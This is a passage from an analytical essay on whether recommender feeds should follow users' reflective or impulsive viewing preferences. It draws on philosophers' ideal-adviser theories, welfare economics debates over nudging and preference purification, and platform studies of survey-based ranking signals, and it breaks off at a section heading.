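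Frankfurt's account concerns which desires are a person's own, and he does not claim that satisfying them is enough for a good life. He grants that self-acceptance, which Spinoza thought was the highest good anyone can hope for, can go along with terrible suffering and failure. He does hold that things are important to people only through what they care about. For example, vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about their health. In a footnote, he sets aside the question of whether the standard should be what a person *would* care about if she were properly acquainted with it. Other philosophers have built theories on what people would care about under such conditions.

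### The same person with better information

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information" (quoted in Murphy 1999). Loeb (1995) quotes a shorter description, "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". During this process, the person has to picture the facts vividly and repeatedly, without anyone praising her, blaming her or appealing to authority. A woman who watches share-tipping videos because she thinks they will make her rich would presumably lose interest once she had fully absorbed the facts about such tips.

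But Brandt's test depends on how facts would change a desire, which may differ from the change they justify. Allan Gibbard objected that someone who vividly and repeatedly imagined what goes on inside other people's bodies might lose all desire to dine with them. It would not follow that dinner with friends is bad for him. And if a smoker still craved cigarettes after taking in every fact about lungs, the craving would count as rational by Brandt's definition.

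Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids a different problem, which philosophers call the conditional fallacy. A fully informed viewer would not want to watch the documentary, because she would already know everything in it, but the actual viewer might still benefit from it. Railton therefore treats the informed self as an adviser. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the passage in which he imagines a person A who becomes A+, with complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her surroundings and no faults in her reasoning about means and ends. For Railton, A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were back in A's actual circumstances.

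Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would be hard on his stomach. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows this, would want him to want clear fluids.

Such an adviser would not automatically side with the viewer's deliberative preference. She might know that the documentary is dull, or that the viewer will give up on it after five minutes and go back to the clips, and so hope that the viewer picks a travel series instead. By this standard, the viewer's decision at lunch is only an estimate of what is good for her, based on what she knows.

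### Could one adviser compare all of a person's possible lives?

David Velleman argued in 1988 that there is no single way of being "vividly informed". The viewer could picture the consequences of a late night as a number of lost hours, as a film of herself snapping at a colleague, or as a story that a friend tells about her. All three could be accurate, yet each could leave her with a different desire.

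Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. To compare lives, the adviser has to know what each would be like. If she only reads reports, she misses what people can learn only by living a life. If she lives them one after another, her memories get in the way. She can't find out what it is like to be Amish and unaware of other ways of life if she remembers a career in television. Sobel also considers making her forget each life and then restoring all the memories at the end. But a person who suddenly remembered thousands of lives might not have a single point of view, or even be sane. She might also think of her ordinary self as other people think of someone with severe brain damage, and wish that self dead, which would be a poor guide to what is good for it.

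Rosati (1995), who calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, argues that no single perspective could take in all the lives a person might lead. What a life is like depends partly on the character of the person living it. A shy woman and a brash one would learn different things from the same career in politics, and nobody can be both at once. Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who has absorbed all that information may care about such different things that the viewer has no more reason to listen to her than to a stranger.

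In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to one of Rosati's objections, that the theory identifies a person with her current motivations even though she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu counts those ideals among her motivations. The adviser then at least starts with the viewer's ideals, though nothing guarantees that the adviser will keep them once she knows everything. One could require the adviser to care about the viewer, but caring about someone largely means wanting what is good for her, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

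Asking less of the adviser seems more promising. A viewer choosing between a documentary and an hour of clips doesn't need to compare every life she could lead. She has spent evenings both ways and remembers what they were like. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are therefore much stronger against a claim about what is good for her over ten years of evenings, which could change what she cares about, than against a claim about tonight. Velleman's objection applies even to tonight, since she still has to picture tomorrow's tiredness in some particular way.

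*Ideal Decisions* (2005), a post on the same blog, raises an older puzzle about whether something is good for a person because her ideal self would choose it, or whether her ideal self would choose it because it is good for her. If it is already good, her ideal self only recognises this reliably, and we still don't know what makes it good. If the choice makes it good, it isn't obvious why the chooser needs so much information. David Enoch compared relying on an ideal self with telling the time. We trust someone who reads a watch in good light because the light helps her see something that doesn't depend on her. But idealised-preference theorists typically think that the ideal response *constitutes* the good rather than tracking something independent of it, a point made in *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum discussion of Sobel's paper.

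Railton offers a partial answer by observing that people usually wonder whether something they desire is really good for them because they feel they know too little about it or about themselves. Appealing to an informed adviser extends this standard, which people already apply to their own desires. That seems a decent reason to prefer informed desires to ignorant ones, but it doesn't show that desiring something when informed makes it good.

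### When the impulse is the better guide

Nomy Arpaly's best-known counterexample to the idea that more thought and information always improve a person's preferences is Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, which he believes is stealing from Jim's owner. He thinks it over, decides to turn Jim in, and gets his chance when two men looking for runaways question him. But he can't do it, and he blames his own weakness. Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit, because he has come to see Jim as a person during their time together and is responding to that, even though his principles don't yet reflect it.

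Huck's case, though, is about what he owes Jim rather than what is good for Huck. Another of Arpaly's examples is closer to the question. Emily has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry, but she is restless and unhappy in the programme and eventually leaves, thinking that she is being irrational. Her unhappiness is in fact a response to the work not suiting her talents or interests. Arpaly thinks Emily acts more rationally by leaving than she would by following her best judgement.

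Huck's and Emily's feelings were responses to relevant facts that their judgement had missed, but impulses aren't generally that wise. A viewer's urge to keep watching a clip that is already playing probably isn't a response to anything important in her life. But if she has passed over documentaries every evening for a year, she may have noticed something about them, or about herself, that she doesn't take into account at lunch.

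Deliberation can also start from desires that poor options have distorted. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour, which he called an adaptive preference. It forms without the person noticing, unlike the Stoic's deliberate effort to want only what he can have. A viewer whose feed hasn't offered her a long film in years might think carefully and conclude that she doesn't care for them. Thinking longer might not help, because she would be relying on tastes the feed had already narrowed. She could find out more by watching a few long films. But not every such change is a loss. A runner who injures his knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to fewer options, and it would be odd to tell him he doesn't really like it.

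Some considered tastes may only echo what other people admire. Watson describes a woman brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong, who may feel guilty at the thought of it even though she sees no reason to stay married. She may still call divorce wicked, but Watson denies that this is one of her values, because the attitude comes entirely from her upbringing and not from her present judgement. "I ought to watch more foreign films" could be the same sort of attitude. When Milkman and colleagues asked volunteers how much various films were "should" films, a high score might have meant that a film was worth watching or that educated people approve of it. A viewer could ask herself whether she would still want to see a documentary if nobody would ever know. Even a "no" wouldn't prove that she only wanted prestige, since talking about a film with friends is one of the pleasures of seeing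 it.

A person may have no settled preference for deliberation to find. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein began around 1970, many people chose a likely small prize, such as an 8 in 9 chance of $4, over an unlikely large one, such as a 1 in 9 chance of $40, but then set a higher selling price on the bet they had turned down. People pay more attention to the size of the prize when setting a price, and to the odds when choosing. They had time to think in both tasks, so it is hard to say which answer gives the deliberative preference.

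Questions about life as a whole have a similar problem. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, conclude that people who rate their own happiness form a judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind, rather than reporting a stable inner state, so the context of the question has a large effect. A preference that a question helped create can still be worth having, but in that case reflection helped make the preference rather than simply discovering it.

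### Which reflecting self?

The viewer may reach different conclusions depending on whether she reflects at lunch, the next morning or a month later. At lunch, she ranks the documentary first, an early night second and the clips last. The next morning, she is tired and wishes she had gone to bed early, though she is glad the clips took no effort to watch. A month later, she and her sister still joke about one of the clips, while she would probably have forgotten a good night's sleep.

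| When she reflects | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch that day | Documentary | Early night | Clips |
| The next morning | Early night | Clips | Documentary |
| A month later | Clips | Documentary | Early night |

Letting these selves vote doesn't help, because each option loses to another by two votes to one. The documentary beats an early night, an early night beats the clips, and the clips beat the documentary.

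None of them is clearly the best judge either. At lunch, she has to predict an evening that hasn't happened. The next morning, she is suffering the after-effects of the evening and no longer enjoying it. A month later, she depends on memory, which can differ a good deal from the experience. A scratch near the end of a recording may ruin a listener's memory of a symphony even though he enjoyed the half hour before it. Psychologists have found that people tend to remember an episode by its most intense moment and its end, with little regard for how long it lasted.

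Suppose the viewer enjoys fifty minutes of clips at 6 out of 10 and the last ten minutes at 2, while an hour of a nature series would have been a steady 5. Her average enjoyment of the clips is (50 × 6 + 10 × 2)/60 ≈ 5.3, slightly higher than for the series. But if she remembers the clips as the average of their best moment and their end, she remembers them as a 4, and she will wish she had watched the series, though she would have enjoyed it less.

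Velleman, Sobel and Rosati deny that a person has a single ideal self who could settle what is good for her. Some economists give an inner rational agent the same role. Frankfurt's idea of caring suggests a more practical test, which is whether she keeps wanting the same thing from one occasion to the next. If she wants the same thing each time she reflects, there is no need to decide which occasion to trust. The phone limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment are a fairly good example, because most people who received the tool for setting them still had limits on after many weeks and many chances to change their minds. One answer to one question is much weaker evidence. But agreement over time shows at most that a preference is stable, since people can be wrong about the same thing for years.

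### Theories on which neither preference settles it

An essay from the Happier Lives Institute lists three standard theories of well-being: desire theories, hedonism and objective list theories. Brandt's and Railton's accounts are desire theories, because they define a person's good by what she would want under certain conditions. The other two define it differently.

Hedonists hold that pleasure and the absence of suffering are what is good for the viewer. If the clips give her a better balance of pleasure over suffering than the documentary, counting the next day's tiredness, they are better for her, whatever she thinks on reflection. Both her preferences are only evidence of what is good for her, and the deliberative one is not always the better evidence. Her impulse may be a good guide to what she will enjoy in the next minute but a bad guide to how she will feel tomorrow. Hedonism is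 awkward for anyone worried about feeds, because it implies that a feed that kept her blissfully happy all her life would be ideal for her, even if she learned nothing and saw nobody.

Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These often include knowledge, friendship and achievement. Whether a documentary provides more of these goods than a silly clip depends on what each does for a viewer. A bad documentary can leave her with false beliefs, and the silly clips she sends her sister every night may do more for their relationship than anything else she watches.

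The usual objection is that a person might not care about or enjoy the goods on such a list. Railton thought an idea of someone's good was intolerably alienated if that good might never engage him, and Rosati expresses a similar worry when she demands that a person's good be connected with what the person cares about. Some philosophers therefore combine the theories and say that knowledge or friendship benefits a person only if she also enjoys it. Even if one of these lists is right, whether anyone may act on it against her wishes is a separate question about paternalism.

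The essay also discusses life satisfaction, which is popular with social scientists. It argues that defining well-being as satisfaction with one's life amounts to a desire theory about one's life as a whole, and it rejects that view as implausible. If this is right, asking people how satisfied they are would not avoid the disagreement.

### Being oneself on a feed

Brown applies Frankfurt's ideas to recommenders, though his subject is authenticity, not well-being. He distinguishes two ways of being authentic. *Volitional alignment* means acting on the desires one endorses on reflection. In his example, a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she had become a painter lacks it. *Self-understanding* means knowing what one's second-order desires are, or forming the right ones from what one knows about oneself. A person can have more of one than the other.

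Brown argues that current recommenders work against volitional alignment by design, because they rely on behaviour that is weak evidence of what people endorse. He also describes a leaked Facebook document about detecting when young people feel "stressed" or "defeated". Critics fear that companies could use such information to target people with advertisements when they are vulnerable, influencing them in ways they could not endorse.

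Watson's objection applies here too. Brown holds that a person's second-order desires constitute who she really is, even when they don't direct what she does. He treats these desires as reflectively endorsed, whereas Frankfurt allowed them to be capricious. The requirement of self-understanding partly answers the objection, since the lawyer may have to find out what suits her before she can form the right desires. But then the desires are right because they match what suits her, not because they are second-order.

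Feeds can help people understand themselves. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". He also imagines a man, Hao, who has long known that he is bisexual but has never treated it as important. Hao sees a lot of LGBTQ+ content in his feed, concludes that he must behave like other members of that community, and decides to explore that side of himself.

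The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that it is up to each person to make up her own mind, and that she gives up this responsibility if she accepts an algorithm's conclusion about what she feels or wants. His example is an Amazon wristband that infers its wearer's mood from her voice. It would be strange for her to cite the wristband's reading as her reason for saying she is angry. Brown replies that neither House nor Hao deferred to an algorithm in this way. The recommendations led them to ask a question, which they answered for themselves.

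The more serious difficulty is that people may misinterpret their recommendations. Hao may see LGBTQ+ content simply because he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents. In another of Brown's invented cases, Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim, notices that her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must still be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her family. In fact, she sees the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. Brown therefore wants recommenders to show users what "people like you" means, though he admits that engineers still lack good ways of explaining the most complex systems. House's story shows that a feed can prompt a discovery, but nobody knows how often feeds do this or how often they mislead people as Farah's did.

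Brown favours giving users more control over what they see, including through recommenders they could talk to, but not complete control. He warns that more control could get in the way of self-discovery, since people can only request what they already know they want. If Spotify had always asked House what she wanted to hear, she probably would not have asked for sapphic music, and she might never have started to wonder.

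Brown proposes building controls that show people how the system has grouped them. A platform might tell a user that she often engages with content popular in the LGBTQ+ community and ask whether she would like more of it. She might learn something about herself, and she could still say no. But if Slovic is right, asking her could also help create a preference for that content.

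## Can welfare economics say which choices count?

Economists have long been able to avoid arguing about what is good for a person by inferring it from her choices. On this approach, if the viewer picks the documentary when she could have had the clips, the documentary is better for her, and economists don't have to claim to know why. Thoma (2020) counts this humility about other people's interests among the reasons to consider the approach liberal.

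The method only works if a person's choices agree with one another. According to *Debiasing or regularisation*, economists used to assume that people can rank every pair of outcomes, that their rankings are consistent and unaffected by irrelevant features of the situation, and that their choices reveal these rankings. If at noon the viewer picks the documentary for that evening, but at 10 p.m. she picks clips instead, the usual rule implies that each is better for her than the other.

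A person's choices can change with her circumstances without contradicting each other. If a user comes home exhausted and picks clips, and at noon would also have picked clips for an exhausted evening, she has one preference that depends on how tired she is. Her choices conflict only if at noon she would have picked something else for that same exhausted evening.

People do make such conflicting choices. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack to be delivered at a set time a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something like a Mars bar than those who chose just after lunch. Their hunger when choosing didn't affect how hungry they would be a week later. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that even if such choices are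 inconsistent, the inconsistency doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the right one.

Laibson (2010) gave another example in a lecture. At a typical American firm, 40% of employees join the retirement savings plan if they have to sign up in the ordinary way, 50% if they only have to tick a box, 70% if they have to say yes or no, and 90% if the firm enrols everyone who doesn't object. He asked which of these figures reflects the employees' interests.

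### Removing the mistakes

One answer is that some choices are mistakes, and that economists should work out what the person would have chosen without the mistake. *How are preferences revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from *normative preferences*, which represent a person's actual interests. It lists five factors that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, third-party marketing, and choices between now and later. At least two apply to the viewer's clips, since the next clip starts by itself and the tiredness comes the next day.

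Beshears and colleagues also describe six approaches that together help to identify normative preferences, though these could conflict in the viewer's case. One is to ask people what they prefer, and she might well say the documentary. Another is to look at what people choose after long experience, because their early choices are usually further from their interests, as Healthcare Economist's *Revealed preferences* (2008) explains. The viewer still picks the clips after hundreds of evenings.

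Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein rely on a similar idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". In their main example, customers in a cafeteria take more of whatever food is at the front of the counter. The director can't simply give people what they would have chosen anyway, because some food has to go at the front, just as some item has to go at the top of a feed.

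Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. So the director should try to find out what her customers would choose under those conditions. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

Economists need some way to identify the viewer's mistake before they can correct it. If her choice at 10 p.m. is a failure of self-control, purification favours the documentary. But she may have made the mistake at noon, by forgetting how much the last three documentaries had bored her, in which case purification favours the clips.

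The economist Robert Sugden objects that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of "as judged by themselves". *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 2* (2019) summarises his argument that one interpretation covers only self-control problems, which he considers fairly rare, and the other lets the nudger's wishes override the chooser's preferences.

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, replies that the standard is clear in many cases, such as when a nudge helps people find what they already know they want or overcome a self-control problem. He accepts that it is harder to apply when people would be content with either outcome, or when the nudge shapes the preference by which they later judge it. In those cases, he suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or looking at what informed people usually select when they have to make an active choice.

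Saying that the viewer has a self-control problem assumes that her choice at noon is the one that counts. If she would be equally glad afterward whether she watched the clips or the documentary, she is one of Sunstein's hard cases. Collins quotes Sugden on such a case in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*. Thomas, a patient, will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him. Any nudge that changes his decision, in either direction, would then make him better off as judged by himself. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), Sugden's point is that preferences that depend on the context can't show which context to adopt.

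### Keeping only what her choices agree on

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to judge welfare without any claim about what a person really wants. They describe each choice by the options available and the *ancillary conditions*. These are features of the situation that may affect what the person picks but are irrelevant to judging which option is best for her, such as the order of a list or when she chooses. They call option A better for her than option B if she never picks B when both are available, under any of the conditions that count.

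Suppose the viewer could also watch a repeat of a quiz show, which she likes less than either alternative at both times.

| Options | Choice at noon | Choice at 10 p.m. | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary or quiz | Documentary | Documentary | Documentary is better |
| Clips or quiz | Clips | Clips | Clips are better |
| Documentary or clips | Documentary | Clips | No ranking |

The criterion therefore rules out the quiz but can't rank the documentary against the clips. In Laibson's example, if everyone who joins the savings plan under one arrangement would also join under any that makes joining easier, then 40 employees in 100 join under all four arrangements, 10 never join, and 50 join under some but not others. The criterion gives a ranking for the first two groups but not for the other 50 employees.

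Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion never ranks options in a cycle. If it ranked *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*, a person offered all three could not pick any of them, but she has to pick one. They also prove that no criterion can rank more pairs than theirs without sometimes overruling a person's choice. So ranking the documentary against the clips means overruling the viewer's choice at either noon or 10 p.m.

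Treating "clips chosen at noon" and "clips chosen at 10 p.m." as different things would avoid the conflict, but then neither choice would help a platform that has to choose for her. "Clips chosen by the platform" would be a third thing, which she has never chosen or turned down.

### Can either choice be disqualified?

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, perhaps because she overlooked something, forgot it or wrongly predicted what would follow. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. Because these visitors don't see the cars coming, we shouldn't infer from their choice that they want to be hit.

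The viewer may also have misunderstood her options. If she thought at 10 p.m. that she would watch clips for five minutes, she wasn't choosing between the documentary and an hour of clips. Disqualifying that choice leaves only the one she made at noon, so the documentary is better. But at noon she may have pictured herself wide awake, though she has come home exhausted every evening for months. If that disqualifies her noon choice instead, the clips are better. If both choices are suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest looking at the choices of similar people whose decisions are not suspect.

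The hardest case is one in which she understood everything. At noon she correctly foresaw how tired she would be, and at 10 p.m. she knew that she would watch for an hour. Strong temptation doesn't mean that she misunderstood her options. Bernheim and Rangel add in a footnote that impairments that stop people from acting on what they want could also be relevant. But we could use this against her 10 p.m. choice only if we knew that she still wanted the documentary then.

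Bernheim and Rangel give an argument for favoring her choice at each time. At noon, she is far enough from the clips that they don't trigger a lapse of self-control. At 10 p.m., she can appreciate a pleasure that she thought about too abstractly at noon. They conclude that we can't tell from her choices alone which argument is right.

A viewer can't settle which of her choices should count just by choosing between them. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a choice between her earlier and later choices has to come before the later one, so she also makes it at a distance from the temptation. If she sets the app at noon to block clips in the evening, that is further evidence of what she wants at a distance, but it can't show whether distance makes her a better judge. The same is true of the phone limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, which people had to set a day ahead. Showing that people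 were mistaken when they later wanted more time requires a further argument.

### Valuing the options themselves

Sugden's *opportunity criterion*, which he proposed in 2004 and developed in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, holds that it is good for people to have more options, whether or not they choose among them consistently. A set of options that contains everything in another set and something more gives a person at least as much opportunity. Sugden uses this criterion instead of looking for a ranking behind people's choices.

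By this standard, there is no need to choose between the viewer's preferences at noon and at 10 p.m. She should be able to pick the documentary or the clips at both times, and it doesn't matter which she watches. A platform would reduce her opportunity if it removed the clips for her own good, or if it dropped the documentary because few people finish it.

Economists usually address their advice to an imaginary planner who wants to increase people's welfare. Infante and colleagues suggest economists could instead address citizens, who might want public decision-makers to respect their choices even if those choices depend on context. Similarly, the viewer may know that she will change her mind by 10 p.m. and still not want an app to hold her to her plan.

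But she may also want that. If she can block clips in advance, she has an extra option at noon but one fewer at 10 p.m. Neither arrangement offers every option the other does, so comparing the sets of options doesn't show which is better.

The criterion also gives little guidance on ranking. A catalogue that contains both the documentary and the clips offers the same options whichever comes first, yet the order strongly affects what people watch. Applying Sugden's approach to a feed would require specifying how easy an option must be to find before it counts as a real opportunity. That could give grounds for condemning a platform that puts documentaries where nobody will see them, but it still wouldn't determine what should come first.

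### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues think purification assumes a perfectly rational person inside the real one. This *inner rational agent* has consistent preferences, but the psychological shell around it gives it poor information and sometimes fails to carry out its decisions. Economists try to discover what the agent wants by removing the effects of the shell. Infante and colleagues object that nobody has explained what kind of reasoning would give the agent its preferences.

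They test the idea on Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to tell which is better all things considered, because there is no formula for how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth. If he can't tell, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whatever is at the front, as Joe does. If rationality required him to have a ranking anyway, he would have to invent one, and there would be no reason to think Joe had that ranking all along.

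Perfect self-control doesn't settle which choice counts for the viewer at 10 p.m. either, because it would help her choose the documentary only if she already judged it to be better.

Infante and colleagues argue against treating System 2 as the inner agent. They say it evolved later than System 1 and mainly helps when System 1 runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself. They also draw on Kahneman's argument that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

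The criticism is strongest when reasoning can't settle a choice, as in the case of SuperReasoner. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when they pay more than they need to for identical electricity, and that a model with two systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. A viewer who swipes through clips while wishing she were watching the documentary is in a similar position. We can find a conflict between what she wants and what she does without imagining a perfect version of her.

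Defenders of purification have tried to do without the inner agent. Hausman holds that preferences are often good evidence of well-being, but that well-being does not consist of satisfying them. On this view, an economist who discards a distorted choice is like a scientist who discards a thermometer reading taken in direct sunlight. But the scientist knows how sunlight affects thermometers, while the economist needs some independent idea of the viewer's well-being to tell whether the choice made at noon or the one made at 10 p.m. is distorted. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

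*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence, which distinguishes procedural rationality (how people reason) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, economists don't need to assume a perfect reasoner inside the person, which answers the psychological objection. However, the viewer could become consistent by choosing the documentary both times or the clips both times, so consistency alone doesn't favour either.

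An experiment could help decide between the two sides. Researchers could turn off autoplay, tell the viewer at 10 p.m. how long she is likely to watch, and remind her at noon how tired she usually is in the evening. Defenders of purification would have to show that these corrections lead her to choose the same thing at both times, which would be evidence of a stable preference behind her choices, whether or not she has an inner agent. Critics would have to show that her choices still differ and that she regards neither as a mistake.

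Infante and colleagues also suggest a more modest use for purified preferences, which they call *regularisation*. An economist who studies where unemployed people live may need to assign one home to each of them, though some have two and others have none. The assignment is convenient but doesn't reveal anyone's true home. A platform that needs a single ranking could likewise decide to count choices made at noon, but it couldn't claim to have discovered what the viewer really wants.

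### The long-run self in platform models

Anyone modelling a platform also has to decide which choices count. Kleinberg and colleagues count only those of the long-run self. Anwar and colleagues define enrichment as whatever users genuinely wish to optimise, and leave open whether that means their stated preferences, their long-term benefit or something else. Their theorems show what follows from assuming that these are the preferences that matter, but don't justify that assumption.

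In the earlier example of present bias, watching more clips was worth +1 by the viewer's own calculation in the evening. It was worth −4 by the long-run calculation, which counts the next day's tiredness in full. Researchers could measure her pleasure, tiredness and present bias perfectly and still not know which calculation to use.

Bernheim and Rangel note that economists who work with present bias usually choose between two standards. Some use the long-run calculation. Others say that a person is better off only if her selves at every moment agree that she is, and this standard gives no answer about the clips.

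One argument for the long-run view is that it matches what the viewer would choose at most points in the week. On Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, she would pick the documentary for Thursday night, and she picks the clips only on Thursday night itself. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that the result depends on whether one counts these perspectives or the choices she actually makes. If she rarely plans her viewing and opens the app every night, most of her actual choices are for clips. Even a choice she rarely makes could be her best, if she makes it when she understands her options most clearly.

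Another argument is that a plan made all at once reflects a single point of view, while an hour of clips results from many separate decisions. Bernheim and Rangel show that if only choices of whole plans count, the best plan for spending over a lifetime is the one that looks best at the start. This supports the long-run view of such plans if the first period is short. It helps less at 10 p.m., because once a later moment arrives, other ways of continuing can also count as best. If the viewer then chooses a whole hour of clips in a single decision, she is also choosing a whole plan, and it still conflicts with the one she made at noon.

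## Can a platform learn deliberative preferences by asking?

The viewer chooses differently at noon and at 10 p.m., so a platform that wants to know what she prefers on reflection might ask her. Platforms can't ask every viewer about every video, so they ask a few people about a few videos, train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and add the predictions to the value model.

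### From an answer to a ranking score

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, uses survey answers to rank videos. Each day, Meta picks a random sample of viewing sessions and asks users one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers group the five possible answers into two categories and train a small model to predict which category a user's answer about a video would fall into. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with a low one move down.

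TikTok does something similar. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give the formula, which in words is

Final score = (weight 1 × Pr(survey answer 1)) + (weight 2 × Pr(survey answer 2)) + … + other scores

The other scores cover predicted likes, follows and so on. One of the survey answers is "I don't like it", which presumably has a negative weight.

Suppose the viewer's platform adds a term for the probability that she would call a video worth her time, and its model estimates this at 0.4 for the clip and 0.8 for the documentary. Without the term, the clip wins by 2.22 to 1.88. With the term at a weight of 1, the documentary wins by 2.68 to 2.62, and it wins at any weight above about 0.85. The survey answers don't determine the weight, because nobody has asked users how many minutes of watching one "worth my time" answer should outweigh, so someone at the company has to choose it.

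The predictions are also rough. Some of the best information comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, which means they accounted for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in those answers.

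Meta reports better results, though on a different measure. When its older rules of thumb picked a video as matching a user's interests, users agreed 48.3% of the time. With the new model they agreed 63.2% of the time, so more than a third of the picks were still wrong. The model takes the main system's predictions of engagement as inputs, so it partly learns from the survey how to reinterpret behaviour. It might learn, for instance, that videos people finish but don't like are often a poor match. It will have trouble with any preference that doesn't show up in a viewer's behaviour or in the survey answers of similar people.

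### What the platforms have disclosed

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they used surveys about individual items. Cunningham and colleagues also collected what companies had made public or employees had leaked. YouTube has asked people what they thought of a video, and Cristos Goodrow wrote on the company's blog in 2021 that it had trained a model to predict the answers "for everyone". Facebook has asked whether a post was "worth your time", and it disclosed that year that it also predicts the answers. According to an internal document, using the predictions to rank political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test in 2020.

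Companies have a commercial reason to do this. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), platform leaders care most about long-run retention, usually measured by the number of people who use the service each day, and would give up a good deal of engagement to increase it. Ranking by predicted engagement does retain people. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that other signals can raise retention further. Several platforms told them that at least one of their models for predicting survey responses correlated with long-term retention, but that others didn't. The researchers knew of no clear public evidence on whether surveys help.

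Meta has since published *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study that asked users of a large video feed in 18 countries three different questions and got about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day from four weeks of past behaviour and other data, with and without the survey answer.

| Survey answer added to the prediction | Correct predictions of next-day return |
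|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| How likely the user thought she was to come back for similar posts | 83.0% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning made a clear difference, but it is the furthest from a deliberative preference because it asks people to forecast their behaviour. A viewer who wishes she could give up the app might truthfully answer "very likely", as Frankfurt's unwilling addict would about his drug. "Was this video worth your time?" comes closer to asking for a considered judgement, but it added nothing. A company that chose its survey questions by how well they predicted tomorrow's visits would drop the question most informative about what viewers endorse.

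But the next day may be too soon to look. Someone who decides she is wasting her evenings could take months to leave. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which a longer test gave a different result. Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month their activity was higher by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts seen, but after two years it was lower. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen relative to a comparison group. These tests used quality scores rather than survey answers, so they show only that the delay can be long.

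Bakhshi and colleagues also tested their question in a live ranking. The system boosted a video if the predicted chance of a "likely to return" answer was above 0.76, demoted it if the chance was below 0.38, and left the rest alone. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026, so the gain was barely distinguishable from zero. Complaints fell by more; people pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often, for example. Meta reported much larger effects from the Reels test, including 5.4% more high survey ratings and 5.2% more engagement, but gave no figure for retention. If a platform ranks videos by how highly it expects people to rate them in a survey, higher ratings in the same survey show that the model works, but not that people are better off.

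### Who answers

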